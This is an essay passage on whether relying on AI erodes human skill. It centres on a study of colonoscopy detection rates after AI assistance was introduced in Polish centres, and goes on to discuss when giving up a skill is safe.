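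The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the AI on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

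Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be small. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have lowered detection. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. There was also no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, which would have shown whether detection fell anyway. Three months is a short time for people with that much experience to lose a skill. They may instead have lost the habit of looking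 carefully because they had got used to the program pointing things out. That would be just as bad for a patient examined without AI, but easier to reverse.

So the study is a good reason to look for loss of skill, but much weaker evidence that AI generally causes it. Confident claims that AI improves learning deserve the same caution. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports the retraction of a 2025 paper that had claimed large benefits for students, after it had been cited hundreds of times.

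### When people can give up a skill

Even if the Polish doctors did get worse at working alone, their patients may be better off overall. Suppose that with AI they find adenomas in 32.4 per cent of patients, four points more than they used to find unaided. If they use it in a share *f* of examinations, they will match their old rate when

32.4*f* + 22.4(1 − *f*) = 28.4,

which gives *f* = 0.6. The 32.4 is invented, but on these figures a hospital that uses AI more than 60 per cent of the time will find more adenomas than before, despite the loss of skill. The calculation assumes that the rate with AI stays the same. It may fall if doctors also become worse at finding the growths that the program misses.

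People have given up many skills without regretting it. Hardly anyone can still work out a square root by hand, for example. This loss is harmless partly because calculators are very reliable and there is always another one nearby, but mainly because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, which doesn't require the lost skill. Lean may do something similar for mathematicians. With Lean versions of long proofs, they could safely stop verifying those proofs line by line, as long as they could still read a formal statement and tell whether it matches what they meant.

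A missed adenoma is different, because nothing on the screen marks it. Only someone who could have found it unaided is likely to notice that the program missed it, and the patient may not learn of the mistake for years. It would be reckless to let the skill of finding adenomas unaided disappear while the program still makes mistakes that a good doctor would catch. If programs improve until doctors can add nothing, the main reason to keep the skill will be to have someone who can work when the program fails or is unavailable.

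Not everyone has to keep the skill. The patient could never diagnose her own leg, so she loses nothing by asking a chatbot, as long as enough doctors can still tell when chatbots are wrong. Hospitals could have some doctors regularly work without AI, or record their own findings before they see the program's. Doctors working without AI would miss some growths that the program would have found, so some present patients would get worse care in order to protect future ones.
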